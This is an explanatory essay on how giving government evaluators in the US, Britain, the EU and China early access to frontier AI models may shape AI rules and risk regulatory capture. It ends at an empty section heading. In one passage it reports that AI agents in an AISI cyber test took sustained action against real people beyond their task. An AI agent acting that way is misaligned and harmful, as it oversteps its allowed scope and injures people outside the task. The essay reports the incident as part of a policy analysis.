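# How giving governments early access to AI models may shape the rules for AI companies

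## What is pre-release government access, and who sets its terms?

Pre-release government access is a government body's use of an AI model before the developer releases it to customers or the public. It concerns frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A company that develops such a model and supplies it for testing is called its provider. Officials who receive a model run evaluations, which are sets of tasks with a method of scoring. Testers may ask the model to break into a practice computer network or find the mistake in a laboratory protocol, and they record how far it gets and whether its built-in safeguards stop it.

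Providers have a stake in what governments do with test results, because the findings can inform rules that delay a product or raise its cost. Rules here include laws, agency regulations, official thresholds, test standards and codes of practice, whether binding or voluntary. A provider influences a rule when its actions change the rule's content or timing. Plenty of this influence is harmless. For example, an engineer who warns an official that a proposed test measures the wrong thing probably improves the rule. Regulatory capture refers only to influence that repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry. Governments also gain from early access, because officials learn what a model can do before customers do, which gives them some leverage over its provider.

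### Evaluators and regulators

An evaluator tests products and reports what it finds. A regulator writes or enforces rules, and can usually fine a company or keep a product off the market. A single agency sometimes does both. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, for example, crashes cars with dummies inside into walls, publishes the data and sets national safety standards (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

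For AI, the United States and Britain have mostly kept the two jobs separate. The American evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST. By November 2026 it had been renamed CAISSI. The last two letters stand for "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Its duties, which NIST lists in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. They do not include licensing models or fining providers.

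Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has evaluated frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It has no power to make rules, but it lists "to shape global policymaking" among its aims. It publishes the trends it observes partly so that governments, industry and the public work from the same facts.

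An evaluator's findings can influence rules in several ways, most of them informal. The most direct is for other officials to take part in the testing. Evaluators from across the US government can join CAISI's tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes on the national security risks of AI. CAISI also coordinates with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, any of which may later have to decide what to require of AI companies in its field.

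Test standards can also shape rules, though more slowly. CAISI's work with models informs NIST guidance on how to test them, such as a draft on measuring "uplift", the extra ability a model gives a person attempting a task. NIST is taking public comments on the draft until 22 February 2027. Such guidance isn't binding at first, but a legislature or regulator can later write it into a rule. Government purchasing can have a similar effect. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal government's buying agency, to support evaluation during procurement. A test that companies must pass to sell to the government works much like a rule for those that want its business.

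Officials sometimes base a legal category on test results. Under the executive order of June 2026, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency set the cyber capability threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

The American separation is also less clear than the list of agencies suggests. The small centre that tests American models also represents the United States abroad, where its job, according to NIST, is to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

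### One model's route to release

OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, went through an early form of the American process in 2024, after OpenAI had signed an agreement with the U.S. AI Safety Institute. On 29 August 2024 NIST, in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each gave the institute access to the company's major new models before and after public release, and provided for joint research on testing methods and ways to reduce risk. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding, so a company that withdrew would have faced embarrassment and perhaps the government's displeasure, but no penalty under the agreement.

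The provider then hands over the model, frequently in a version with reduced or removed safeguards, as NIST reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* in May 2026. Safeguards can fail, and attackers look for ways around them, so a national security tester wants to measure what the model can do without them. If the model refuses every question about a nerve agent, the tester learns that the refusal works but almost nothing about what the model knows.

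The American and British institutes jointly tested o1's skill at hacking, biology, and software and AI development. The American team found that o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, while the best comparison model solved 35%. The AI Security Institute lists the evaluation under 18 December 2024, just after a similar joint test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer agreements also support testing in classified environments, which presumably lets officials use questions and targets that they could not show to company staff who lack security clearance.

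Next the findings go back to the provider. In 2024 the American institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give OpenAI and Anthropic feedback on possible safety improvements. In NIST's 2026 account, the agreements likewise support information-sharing and drive "voluntary product improvements". Companies are less certain to receive findings from the classified cyber benchmarks that the June 2026 order created. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office notes that the director of the NSA decides when to share those assessments with developers and researchers.

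The provider decides whether and when to release a model. OpenAI released the full version of o1 on 5 December 2024, thirteen days before the institutes published their results. NIST announced no government power to delay a release. If the tests had found something alarming, officials would have had to persuade OpenAI to add a safeguard or hold the model back for a while, and the company could still have gone ahead. Officials saw the model early, but the public had no independent opinion to consult when o1 came out.

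### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Along with Anthropic and OpenAI, that made five companies, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The parties had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, so a change of government had changed the terms. It is hard to judge exactly what changed because the administration did not disclose the details of the agreements.

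NIST also reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that companies had not released. This is the only official count. The preceding sentence in the announcement covers assessments both before and after release, so the count does not show how many took place before release. CAISI gave no breakdown by company or year. It also did not disclose how many evaluations led a provider to change anything, which would be more useful for judging whether access works.

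On 11 May, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had removed the announcement (Rozen, 2026, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*). The link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's general website. Neither the department nor the White House immediately answered Reuters' questions. *The White House is at war with itself*, in The Next Web, added that someone had told CAISI staff to take the page down without telling them why. Copies of the text survive. Nobody has reported that the agreements lapsed, and the page's removal is poor evidence that they did.

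### Who may publish the findings

In June 2026 the argument shifted from the agreements to the publication of test results. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources. According to that story, administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who heads a White House office, had directed CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put the new executive order into effect. CAISI was to keep testing models and share the results inside the government. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, asking them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

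NIST's list of the centre's publications has several entries from after June, including new assessments of models and guidance on handling incidents during training and testing. In July CAISI and AISI together examined the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as NIST reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). There are also assessments of two models from another Chinese company, Z.ai. By November the Associated Press was reporting, in the story that ABC News carried, that the centre had stopped publishing its research, which is too strong as a general statement.

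Every model assessment on the list since the reported order concerns a Chinese system. The pause most likely covers American models, which CAISI sees early because their makers cooperate. CAISI needs OpenAI's cooperation to test a model that OpenAI has not released, but it can test a downloadable Moonshot model without Moonshot's help. A pause on only American models would suit the providers if the findings were bad, but the reported motive was officials' fear that criminals or foreign states could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. It is also not clear that the providers wanted the centre weakened, since OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI a week before the story appeared.

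The terms of testing, like the results, are hard to find out. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not released the framework as of 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project had sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents, according to The Information, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

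### Access by law in Europe and China

The European Union has written its access powers into law. Its AI Act of 2024 places special duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will, which can happen well before release. It must also run its own tests on the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents.

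The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties. The Commission can demand documents and information under Article 91 of the Act. The office can evaluate the model directly under Article 92, through a programming interface or with the source code, if the documents are not enough to judge compliance or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. Article 93 lets the Commission ask the provider to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses access for an evaluation faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act gave the Commission these powers over general-purpose models from 2 August 2026.

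Even so, the Act does not require a provider to hand over a finished model and wait for approval. Instead, the AI Office normally receives a written report about the model. Providers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act, and signatories normally give the office this Model Report by the time they put the model on the European market. It describes the provider's tests, its safeguards and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. European officials can therefore compel more than American officials can, but they may still see less of the model itself before its launch.

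China comes closest to requiring prior approval. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services open to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, Article 17 requires its provider to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and its provincial offices run a separate filing process for large models before launch. The provider submits a report on its own security assessment, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions, and gives officials a way to query the model. Article 19 requires providers to cooperate with inspections and explain their training data and algorithms.

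Much of the Chinese process concerns content, including whether answers respect "core socialist values", so it overlaps only partly with American and British testing for dangerous abilities. The measures also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. A Chinese provider could therefore train and run a very capable system internally without filing it under these rules.

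| | Voluntary or compulsory | What the provider hands over | Who may publish findings | Who may block release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary, under agreements with CAISI | The model, often with reduced or removed safeguards | CAISI, subject to White House direction | The provider decides; CAISI has no veto |
| Britain | Voluntary, under agreements and public pledges | Access to the model, and in some partnerships research data | AISI | The provider decides; AISI has no veto |
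| European Union | Compulsory for models with systemic risk | Notice and documents; the model too if the AI Office decides to evaluate it | The Commission, within its duty to protect trade secrets; Code signatories publish summaries where needed to assess or reduce risk | No approval step; the Commission can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| China | Compulsory for public services that could shape opinion | Security assessment, data-labelling rules, keyword list, test questions and a way to query the model | The internet regulator publishes lists of filed services; the measures do not require it to publish test results | The internet regulator, by not accepting the filing |

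The American row describes the CAISI agreements, but the government also has other ways to put pressure on providers. Bloomberg reported that earlier in 2026 the government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. The government also designated the company a supply chain risk after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Neither step enforced a testing agreement, but a provider deciding whether to volunteer a model will have noticed both.

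### Who can refuse

Under a voluntary system, the provider is the first party that can refuse access, and a dispute in Britain in 2025 showed how little anyone else could do about it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most advanced model, in March but did not publish the model card, a document describing the model and its safety tests, until weeks later. In August, Time magazine reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google and other companies had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. One of those commitments was to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in assessing a model's risks.

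The letter, which the campaign group PauseAI organised, asked Google to name the government agencies and other outside testers for every future release and to give the exact dates of their testing. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that AISI had been among the testers of Gemini 2.5. The dates mattered because a test that starts after launch can find problems only once customers already have the model. The parliamentarians had no statute to cite and no official to appeal to, so the dispute ended as a disagreement about what Google's promise had meant.

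The AI Security Institute (AISI) has since built closer ties with the companies. It has a research partnership with Google DeepMind that covers shared access to data and joint publications. The British government has also signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere, and each memorandum includes a commitment to work with AISI. These arrangements make cooperation more routine, but they did not prevent a second kind of refusal, which came from a foreign government.

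On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head had helped to halt CAISI's public reports in June. Together, these episodes suggest that by the autumn this office had more say than CAISI over who saw new American models early and who heard about the results.

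A senior official gave Politico two reasons. The administration wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and the developers were "American companies". The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model from those companies. The first reason is easy to understand, since a model that can find unknown software flaws endangers anyone who has not yet fixed them. The claim about policy fits the record less well, because in 2024 the two countries' institutes tested o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet together before release, although under a different president.

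Anthropic appears to have complied. It withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI and announced that only a set of US organisations could use the model while it worked with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute. Anthropic and OpenAI both declined to comment on the request, so it is unknown how willingly either would have complied.

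In August, AISI had disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, beyond anything their task called for, and it had paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most testing resumed around 1 October, after the institute tightened internet access and added live monitoring. A cautious provider might have hesitated to send it a powerful new model that September anyway. But the American official did not cite the incident as a reason, and it would not explain a policy that supposedly applied to every new frontier model.

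The request seems to have lasted less than three weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed it and that American developers could again give AISI early access (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). The account comes from a single newspaper, and neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately responded to Reuters. If it is right, AISI regained access because officials in Washington changed their minds. Bloomberg describes the institute as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, and its budget is about eight times CAISI's, but it has no legal power of its own to make an American provider hand over a model.

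## How could giving access change the rules?

A provider that lets CAISI or AISI test an unreleased model gives officials access they could hardly get elsewhere, and often help from the engineers who built it. That could change the rules in at least six ways. All six are hypotheses, but each should produce observable evidence if it is true, so it is possible to say in advance what would count against it.

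*The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), by the economist George Stigler, gives the classic account of why companies try to influence regulation. It treats rules as goods that an industry acquires from the state. The state can supply things that nobody else can, such as subsidies and barriers against new competitors, and the industry gives politicians votes and money in return. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes Stigler's conclusion that regulation is generally "designed and operated primarily for" the industry's benefit, and pairs it with Mancur Olson's point that small groups organize more easily than large ones. Suppose a rule moves $1 billion from the American public to five companies. Each company gains $200 million and each American loses about $3, so the companies will hire lobbyists and almost no one will write a letter to object.

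Stigler's theory explains why a company would want to change the rules better than it explains how giving access could change them. His account would fit an open trade in which a company lets a government test its models in return for relief from other laws, but access could change rules without any trade. Political scientists have also come to doubt that most lobbying works by exchange. Serlin and You (2026), who study lobbying on trade policy, write that the quid pro quo model fits poorly with a large body of evidence on how lobbyists work. They point to an older alternative in which lobbyists give help without asking for anything in return.

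### Free help for busy officials

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) set out to explain why lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if they are trying to buy votes or change minds. The sums they give are also strangely small. One careful study implied that farm groups won votes on the 1985 farm bill by raising their contributions by about $180.

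Hall and Deardorff argue that legislators have plenty of opinions but too little time, staff and knowledge to act on them. A lobbyist gives an allied legislator analysis, political intelligence and labour, which help her do more on an issue they both care about without changing her preferences.

The form of a company's help affects where the benefit goes, because finished analysis on one subject can free evaluators to work on others. In a hypothetical example, an agency's evaluators have 1,000 working days a year and divide them evenly between hacking tests and all other subjects. A company gives them analysis on hacking that would have taken them 200 days. If they still want an even split, they move 100 of their own days from hacking to the other subjects. Hacking and the other subjects then each get the equivalent of 600 days of work, so half of the benefit goes to subjects the company's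 analysis didn't cover.

Now suppose the company instead lends one engineer for a day whenever the agency spends a day testing the company's model. Each day of hacking work then takes half as much of the agency's own staff time. The agency might move 100 of its own days into hacking tests, which would give it 1,200 days of work on hacking and leave 400 for everything else. Hall and Deardorff call this a matching grant and think most lobbying resembles it. How much the other work shrinks depends on how willing the agency is to swap one subject for another.

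Hall and Deardorff's model concerns legislators, but pre-release access looks a lot like a matching grant to an agency. The agency needs people to test an AI model, so accepting one means assigning staff. Those staff produce findings about whatever the provider made easy to study. Colleagues who write rules then use the findings available to them, and the rules come to focus on those subjects. This can happen even if the officials are honest and believe in every test they run. Hall and Deardorff describe the equivalent in Congress as representation compromised "without individual representatives being compromised".

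They also argue that a lobbyist has no reason to mislead an official who shares the same goal, though they concede that their goals can differ in the details. An AI company and a government tester both want to know whether a model can write malware, but they may want different things if the answer could delay the model's launch.

Too much information can also be a problem. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described how a company can gain control of a rule through the sheer volume of what it submits, which she called information capture. American agencies have to consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and a court may strike the rule down if they overlook an important one, but nothing comparable stops a company from submitting far more than anyone can read. Officials spend their time processing the comments,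 and groups with small budgets give up.

Direct access is probably less vulnerable to this than written submissions, because testers choose what to run. The European system is more exposed, because the AI Office normally begins with a long report by the provider.

If free help from companies influences officials, an agency's work should gradually shift towards the subjects companies help with most, and shift back when the help stops. Finding that an agency covered the same subjects and made the same recommendations with and without access would be good evidence against this. AISI lost early access to American models in autumn 2026, but the loss was probably too short to test this, since a research programme takes longer to change.

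### Who writes the test

A test used in a rule needs tasks, conditions and a threshold score, and small choices about each can decide which models the rule covers. OpenAI's o1 solved 45% of the hacking challenges that American officials set in 2024. A legal threshold of 40% on that test would have covered the model, but one of 50% would not. The number of attempts allowed would matter too, since a model that fails a challenge once may solve it on the tenth try.

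Engineers at the provider know roughly how their next model will score. They may correctly advise officials that a task is unrealistic or that a threshold is too low to be meaningful, but they have less reason to mention flaws that make a test too easy to pass. If officials accept the advice, they will change the threshold, and a later law may copy the new threshold without anyone reconsidering it.

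Officials need help keeping thresholds up to date. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, observes that many thresholds written before reasoning models appeared would not have covered them, although they were plainly at the frontier. Officials who had seen such a model early could have updated the thresholds sooner.

According to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, industry set or helped to set many of the validation standards at the British and American institutes. Its example is Scale AI, which announced a partnership with the American institute in February 2025. Scale sells data and testing services to AI developers, so it has its own interests, though they are not identical to those of a company whose model is being tested. This kind of cooperation gives companies an opportunity to influence a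 standard, but showing that they did would require knowing what the standard would have been otherwise.

Regulators can be biased even if no company advises them. *Both eyes open* (2023), a paper on markets for private AI regulators, points out that people qualified to regulate an industry are often also qualified to work in it. They may share the industry's assumptions about which risks are real, and those assumptions may happen to suit the industry.

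The best evidence would come from comparing written records of what a provider proposed, what officials first drafted and what they finally adopted. It would count against this route if independent experts without access arrived at the same thresholds, or if the thresholds regularly applied to the next models of the companies that had advised on them.

### When the tested risks become the definition of safety

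Some harms are easier to test than others. An evaluator can count how many practice networks a model breaks into, but it is much harder to measure a model's effect on wages or the concentration of economic power before anyone has used it. If early access produces numbers only for hacking and biology, governments will chart those risks, hire specialists in them and eventually create legal categories for them. Legislators may then think they have dealt with AI safety as a whole, even though they have dealt only with the harms that can be tested in a laboratory.

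The June 2026 executive order's category of "covered frontier model" shows what this could look like. It depends only on cyber capabilities, so it would exclude a model that was poor at hacking and excellent at manipulating voters. But the order is weak evidence that access caused the narrowing. The NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which help set the threshold, already work on cybersecurity and would have cared about hacking without any prompting from a company.

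Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, give the fullest account of how testing could serve companies in this way. They borrow the legal scholar Tim Wu's idea of a "mechanism of change", something a company uses to secure more favourable law in future. Wu mainly had lobbying in mind, but Yew and Judge argue that technical practices can serve the same purpose, and that evaluations do so by making the industry the authority on what counts as dangerous. They cite earlier work by Rodrigo Ochigame, who wrote that the rules technology companies like best are voluntary practices, followed by technical adjustments that do not cut much into profits. Testing a model for a rare catastrophe can fit either description. Anthropic told customers in 2023 that its safety policy, which depends on such tests, would "not alter current uses of Claude".

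Experts on AI policy share some of the worry. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 of them about how industry influences policy. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13 and information management in nine. The experts feared, among other outcomes, regulation that stresses some goals at the expense of others. These are informed opinions about the whole industry, and the interviews did not isolate the effect of pre-release access.

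Some evidence points against the idea that access narrows the meaning of safety. Britain organised the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park around the most advanced models, with AI companies attending, and critics expected it to dwell on human extinction. Yet Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* cites a Bloomberg report that most participants in the closed sessions settled on nearer-term harms, so contact with the companies did not fix the agenda there. More generally, access is not what narrows the meaning of safety if officials had already chosen a subject before any company offered access, or if laws keep addressing harms that nobody has tested for.

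### Access that a provider can take back

An evaluator that receives unreleased models soon comes to depend on them. It hires specialists, plans publications and asks for a larger budget based on work that it can do only if companies cooperate. Its managers know that a company with no legal duty to give access could decline next time. Even without a threat from the company, the managers might soften a report, give the company longer to respond, or keep quiet when colleagues in another department ask whether a stricter law would help.

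Yew and Judge compare AI evaluation with credit rating before the financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies that rated their bonds, which gave the agencies an incentive to rate them generously. A government institute is in a better position because taxpayers fund it, but it has no guaranteed supply of models to evaluate.

This kind of influence is hard to detect because there is no record of what an official decided not to write. Yew and Judge quote Time magazine's report that AISI often does not disclose its results or whether companies acted on them. The institute cites security and intellectual property. Those are good reasons, but an institute afraid of losing access could give the same ones, so its silence alone doesn't show whether it has been influenced.

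Nobody has reported a provider cutting off a government evaluator in retaliation for a finding. Anthropic's refusal to give AISI Mythos 5.1 followed a request from the White House, so it is weak evidence of how providers respond to criticism. Providers also have a reason to keep giving access, because a company that has told its customers about government testing would have to explain why the testing stopped.

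If companies kept supplying models after a series of harsh public reports, that would be strong evidence against this route. It would also be strong evidence if an evaluator wrote about cooperating companies in the same tone as about companies whose models it can download without asking. CAISI could in principle provide this comparison, but its assessments since June 2026 cover only Chinese models, so there is nothing recent to compare them with. The route should be much weaker in the European Union, because a provider of a model with systemic risk can be fined there for refusing an evaluation.

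### Testing in place of a law

A company may also volunteer for testing to make a law seem less necessary. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, explained how this works for pollution. Citizens who want a law have to organise first, which takes time and money. If companies voluntarily cut pollution enough before that happens, a law would add too little to be worth a campaign. Maxwell and colleagues found a matching pattern in American data on toxic chemicals. Companies reduced their releases when membership of conservation groups grew, and the economists took that growth as a sign that regulation had become more likely.

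The public can be better off under this arrangement. Citizens can still campaign, so the companies have to offer them at least as much as they could expect to gain from a campaign after its costs. Everyone then avoids the cost of the political fight. This works only if citizens know what the voluntary measure is worth and their threat to campaign remains real. They can check recorded releases of pollution, but they may have no idea what they are getting from a confidential test of an AI model.

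Voluntary testing can benefit a company if it makes a costly law less likely. In an invented example, a proposed law would cost a company 100 and has a 50% chance of passing, so the company expects to lose 50. Voluntary testing costs it 10 and cuts the law's chance of passing to 20%. The company's expected cost is then 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 30, which is 20 less than without testing.

Suppose the law would be worth 200 to the public, and testing without a law would be worth *v*. Before the company volunteers, the law has a 50% chance of passing, so the public can expect 0.5 × 200 = 100. Afterwards, there is a 20% chance of the law and an 80% chance of testing alone, so the public can expect 0.2 × 200 + 0.8*v* = 40 + 0.8*v*. This is more than 100 only if *v* is more than 75.

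The company gains 20 whatever the tests' value to the public, *v*, as long as legislators find them equally reassuring. If *v* is below 75, the public loses overall, even though the testing itself may do some good.

Maxwell and colleagues would also count the cost of campaigning. If the public would have spent 20 fighting for the law, and testing makes the fight unnecessary, then testing only has to be worth 50 for the public to break even. But if a test found something frightening and raised the chance of the law to 60%, the company would expect to lose 70, while the public could expect 120 + 0.4*v*. In this example, a company with nothing else to gain from testing should volunteer only if it expects the law's chance to end up below 40%. Real companies have other reasons to volunteer, such as finding flaws before customers do, so volunteering does not prove that a company hopes to stop a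 law.

Yew and Judge describe an argument that could make an AI law less likely. Companies present their evaluations as rigorous enough to show when a model has become dangerous, which makes voluntary promises look sufficient. They also present the science of evaluation as young, which makes a binding law look premature. More research makes the tests look more rigorous, and the cycle continues. In a 2024 letter about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had called risk evaluation "nascent" in a 2023 response to officials and urged governments to help it mature.

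The two claims don't really contradict each other. A test can prove that a model can break into a network, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that a model can't, because a more skilled tester might have succeeded. So it is consistent to trust a test that finds danger while doubting one that finds none. This is a decent argument against a law that accepts a pass as proof of safety, but a poor one against a law that requires companies to act when a test finds danger. Yew and Judge rely mostly on what companies have said in public, which shows how testing could be used to resist a law. They do not show that a particular law failed because of testing, and they say plainly that the tests may still protect people.

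A law's poor chances may also lead to voluntary testing, rather than the other way round. In *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Lyon (2000) considered agreements in which a government offers companies some technical help and good publicity for meeting environmental goals. Earlier papers had treated these agreements as a cheap way to avoid clumsy regulation. Lyon showed that they may instead be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has already made a tax impossible. If the same is true of AI, voluntary testing takes hold where a law had little chance anyway. The chance of a law in the example would then be 20% with or without testing, and the public would gain from any test that had some value.

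Telling these accounts apart requires looking at what legislators did after companies agreed to testing. If support for binding bills held steady, or sponsors used the test results to argue for them, the agreements probably did not take the place of a law.

### Rules that only large companies can afford

Access may also lead to stricter rules, and large companies may not mind. Officials who have spent two years testing the models of a few rich developers will tend to regard what those developers do as normal. If they write it into law, every developer may need secure computers, a team to work with the government and time to wait for results. Many of these costs are the same for large and small companies. A process that costs $5 million would take 0.05% of a company's revenue if that revenue is $10 billion, but 10% if it is $50 million. The small company might sell itself or leave the market.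 Stigler thought any industry with enough political power would try to control entry in ways like this.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Ball argues that a threshold written for today's most advanced models will cover a far wider range of models within a few years, and will eventually reach smaller companies that may be unable to comply. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, sees it as more deliberate. It applies the old theory of "bootleggers and Baptists", named after two groups that both wanted bans on selling alcohol, the Baptists because they objected to drinking and the bootleggers because they wanted less competition. In the institute's version, sincere advocates of AI safety lend respectability to companies that would like fewer rivals.

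*AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (Metcalf, 2025) makes the broadest version of the argument. Metcalf defines capture as powerful organisations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly, and considers AI safety a field with enormous potential for it. The article warns of the injustices that captured safety rules could create, and criticises several proposals for preventing them. Under Metcalf's definition, a rule that costs small companies more is capture only if powerful organisations used their power to get it and gained from it unfairly.

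A generous exemption for small developers would largely close this route. The route would also be doubtful if the number of competitors did not fall after the rule took effect, or if the largest companies fought hardest against the rule, since a company that opposes a rule probably doesn't expect to benefit from it.

### Do technology companies ask for barriers?

One reply to Metcalf and the R Street Institute is that technology companies have mostly lobbied for fewer rules or for exemptions, and seldom for rules that keep their rivals out. The examples in Yew and Judge's own paper fit this pattern. Google asked the European Union to exempt open-source software from the AI Act. The AI Alliance, which includes Meta and IBM, asked California for open-source exceptions to SB 1047. Amodei asked for a less prescriptive bill. None of these requests would have hurt start-ups, and an exemption for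 open-source models would probably have helped them.

AI companies sometimes ask for more regulation. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models. Critics saw this as an attempt to keep out competitors, though he also asked senators not to burden smaller companies. A company can also benefit from a barrier it didn't lobby for, if officials copy its practices into the rules. So if companies mostly lobby for less regulation, that weakens the case that they exclude competitors deliberately, but not the case that the rules do so by accident. It also makes Yew and Judge's main complaint, that companies use testing to get weaker rules, more plausible.

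A post on the forum LessWrong, *reverse regulatory capture*, points out that companies can also use accusations of capture to oppose a rule, by claiming that their competitors want it. The post recommends being as sceptical of companies that argue against regulation as of those that argue for it, which seems right. Dickinson, for instance, treats the risk of capture as a reason to pass few new technology laws and leave more to the courts, a conclusion many AI companies would welcome.

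### What governments gain

The strongest reason to expect access to help governments is that companies know much more about their models than officials do. A company that hopes to profit from a model has an incentive to play down its dangers, and an official who has only the company's report cannot easily tell whether it has done so. Access lets officials test the company's claims. If a company says its safeguards stop people from getting help with a biological weapon, testers can try to get that help. If they succeed, the government can use the result to demand a fix or support a law, and the company cannot dismiss it as speculation.

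Early access also affects how much officials need advice from industry. Dickinson cites the argument that agencies turn to industry experts partly because they lack the expertise and resources to regulate new technology themselves. A government whose own staff have tested a dozen frontier models can ask them instead. Access that acts as a subsidy in Hall and Deardorff's sense can therefore make the government less dependent on later subsidies, provided that the staff do not all leave for the companies.

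Early access also gives governments time, because it shows them abilities that many more people will soon have. Ball doubts that a central regulator would work well, but he still lists government testing before release as a possible safeguard. He also notes that competitors who share safety information directly risk breaking antitrust law, so a government or another intermediary may have to pass it between them. An agency that sees several companies' models can do this, and can notice when one company's safeguards are much worse than the rest.

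Governments can learn some things about AI models without access to them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues for the Act's duty to report serious incidents. Without such duties, a regulator may not know that a dangerous model exists, and so can't enforce the rules that apply to it. But incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong, and LawAI warns that the duty depends entirely on what counts as a "serious incident". Testing before release can catch some problems earlier, and it lets officials choose what to look for.

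Companies sometimes treat official access as a burden. In its comments on the draft AI Act, Google argued that protecting privacy would make it difficult to give authorities the direct access to datasets that the draft required. This example concerns datasets rather than models, and Google may have been right about the difficulty. Still, its resistance suggests that access does not always work in a company's favour.

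The claim that access strengthens governments also needs a test. It would be doubtful if officials' findings never differed from what the company had already told them, or if they did but the people who write the rules never heard about them.

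## How did companies and the White House shape the US testing framework of 2026?

Drafts of the executive order behind the US testing framework of 2026 leaked before President Trump signed it. Comparing them with the final order, which is public, can help show whether companies changed the text. Reporters have also described a few of the changes that companies asked for. The framework itself, which sets out how companies hand over their models, is still secret, and almost everything known about its contents comes from unnamed sources.

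### Mythos and the turn towards oversight

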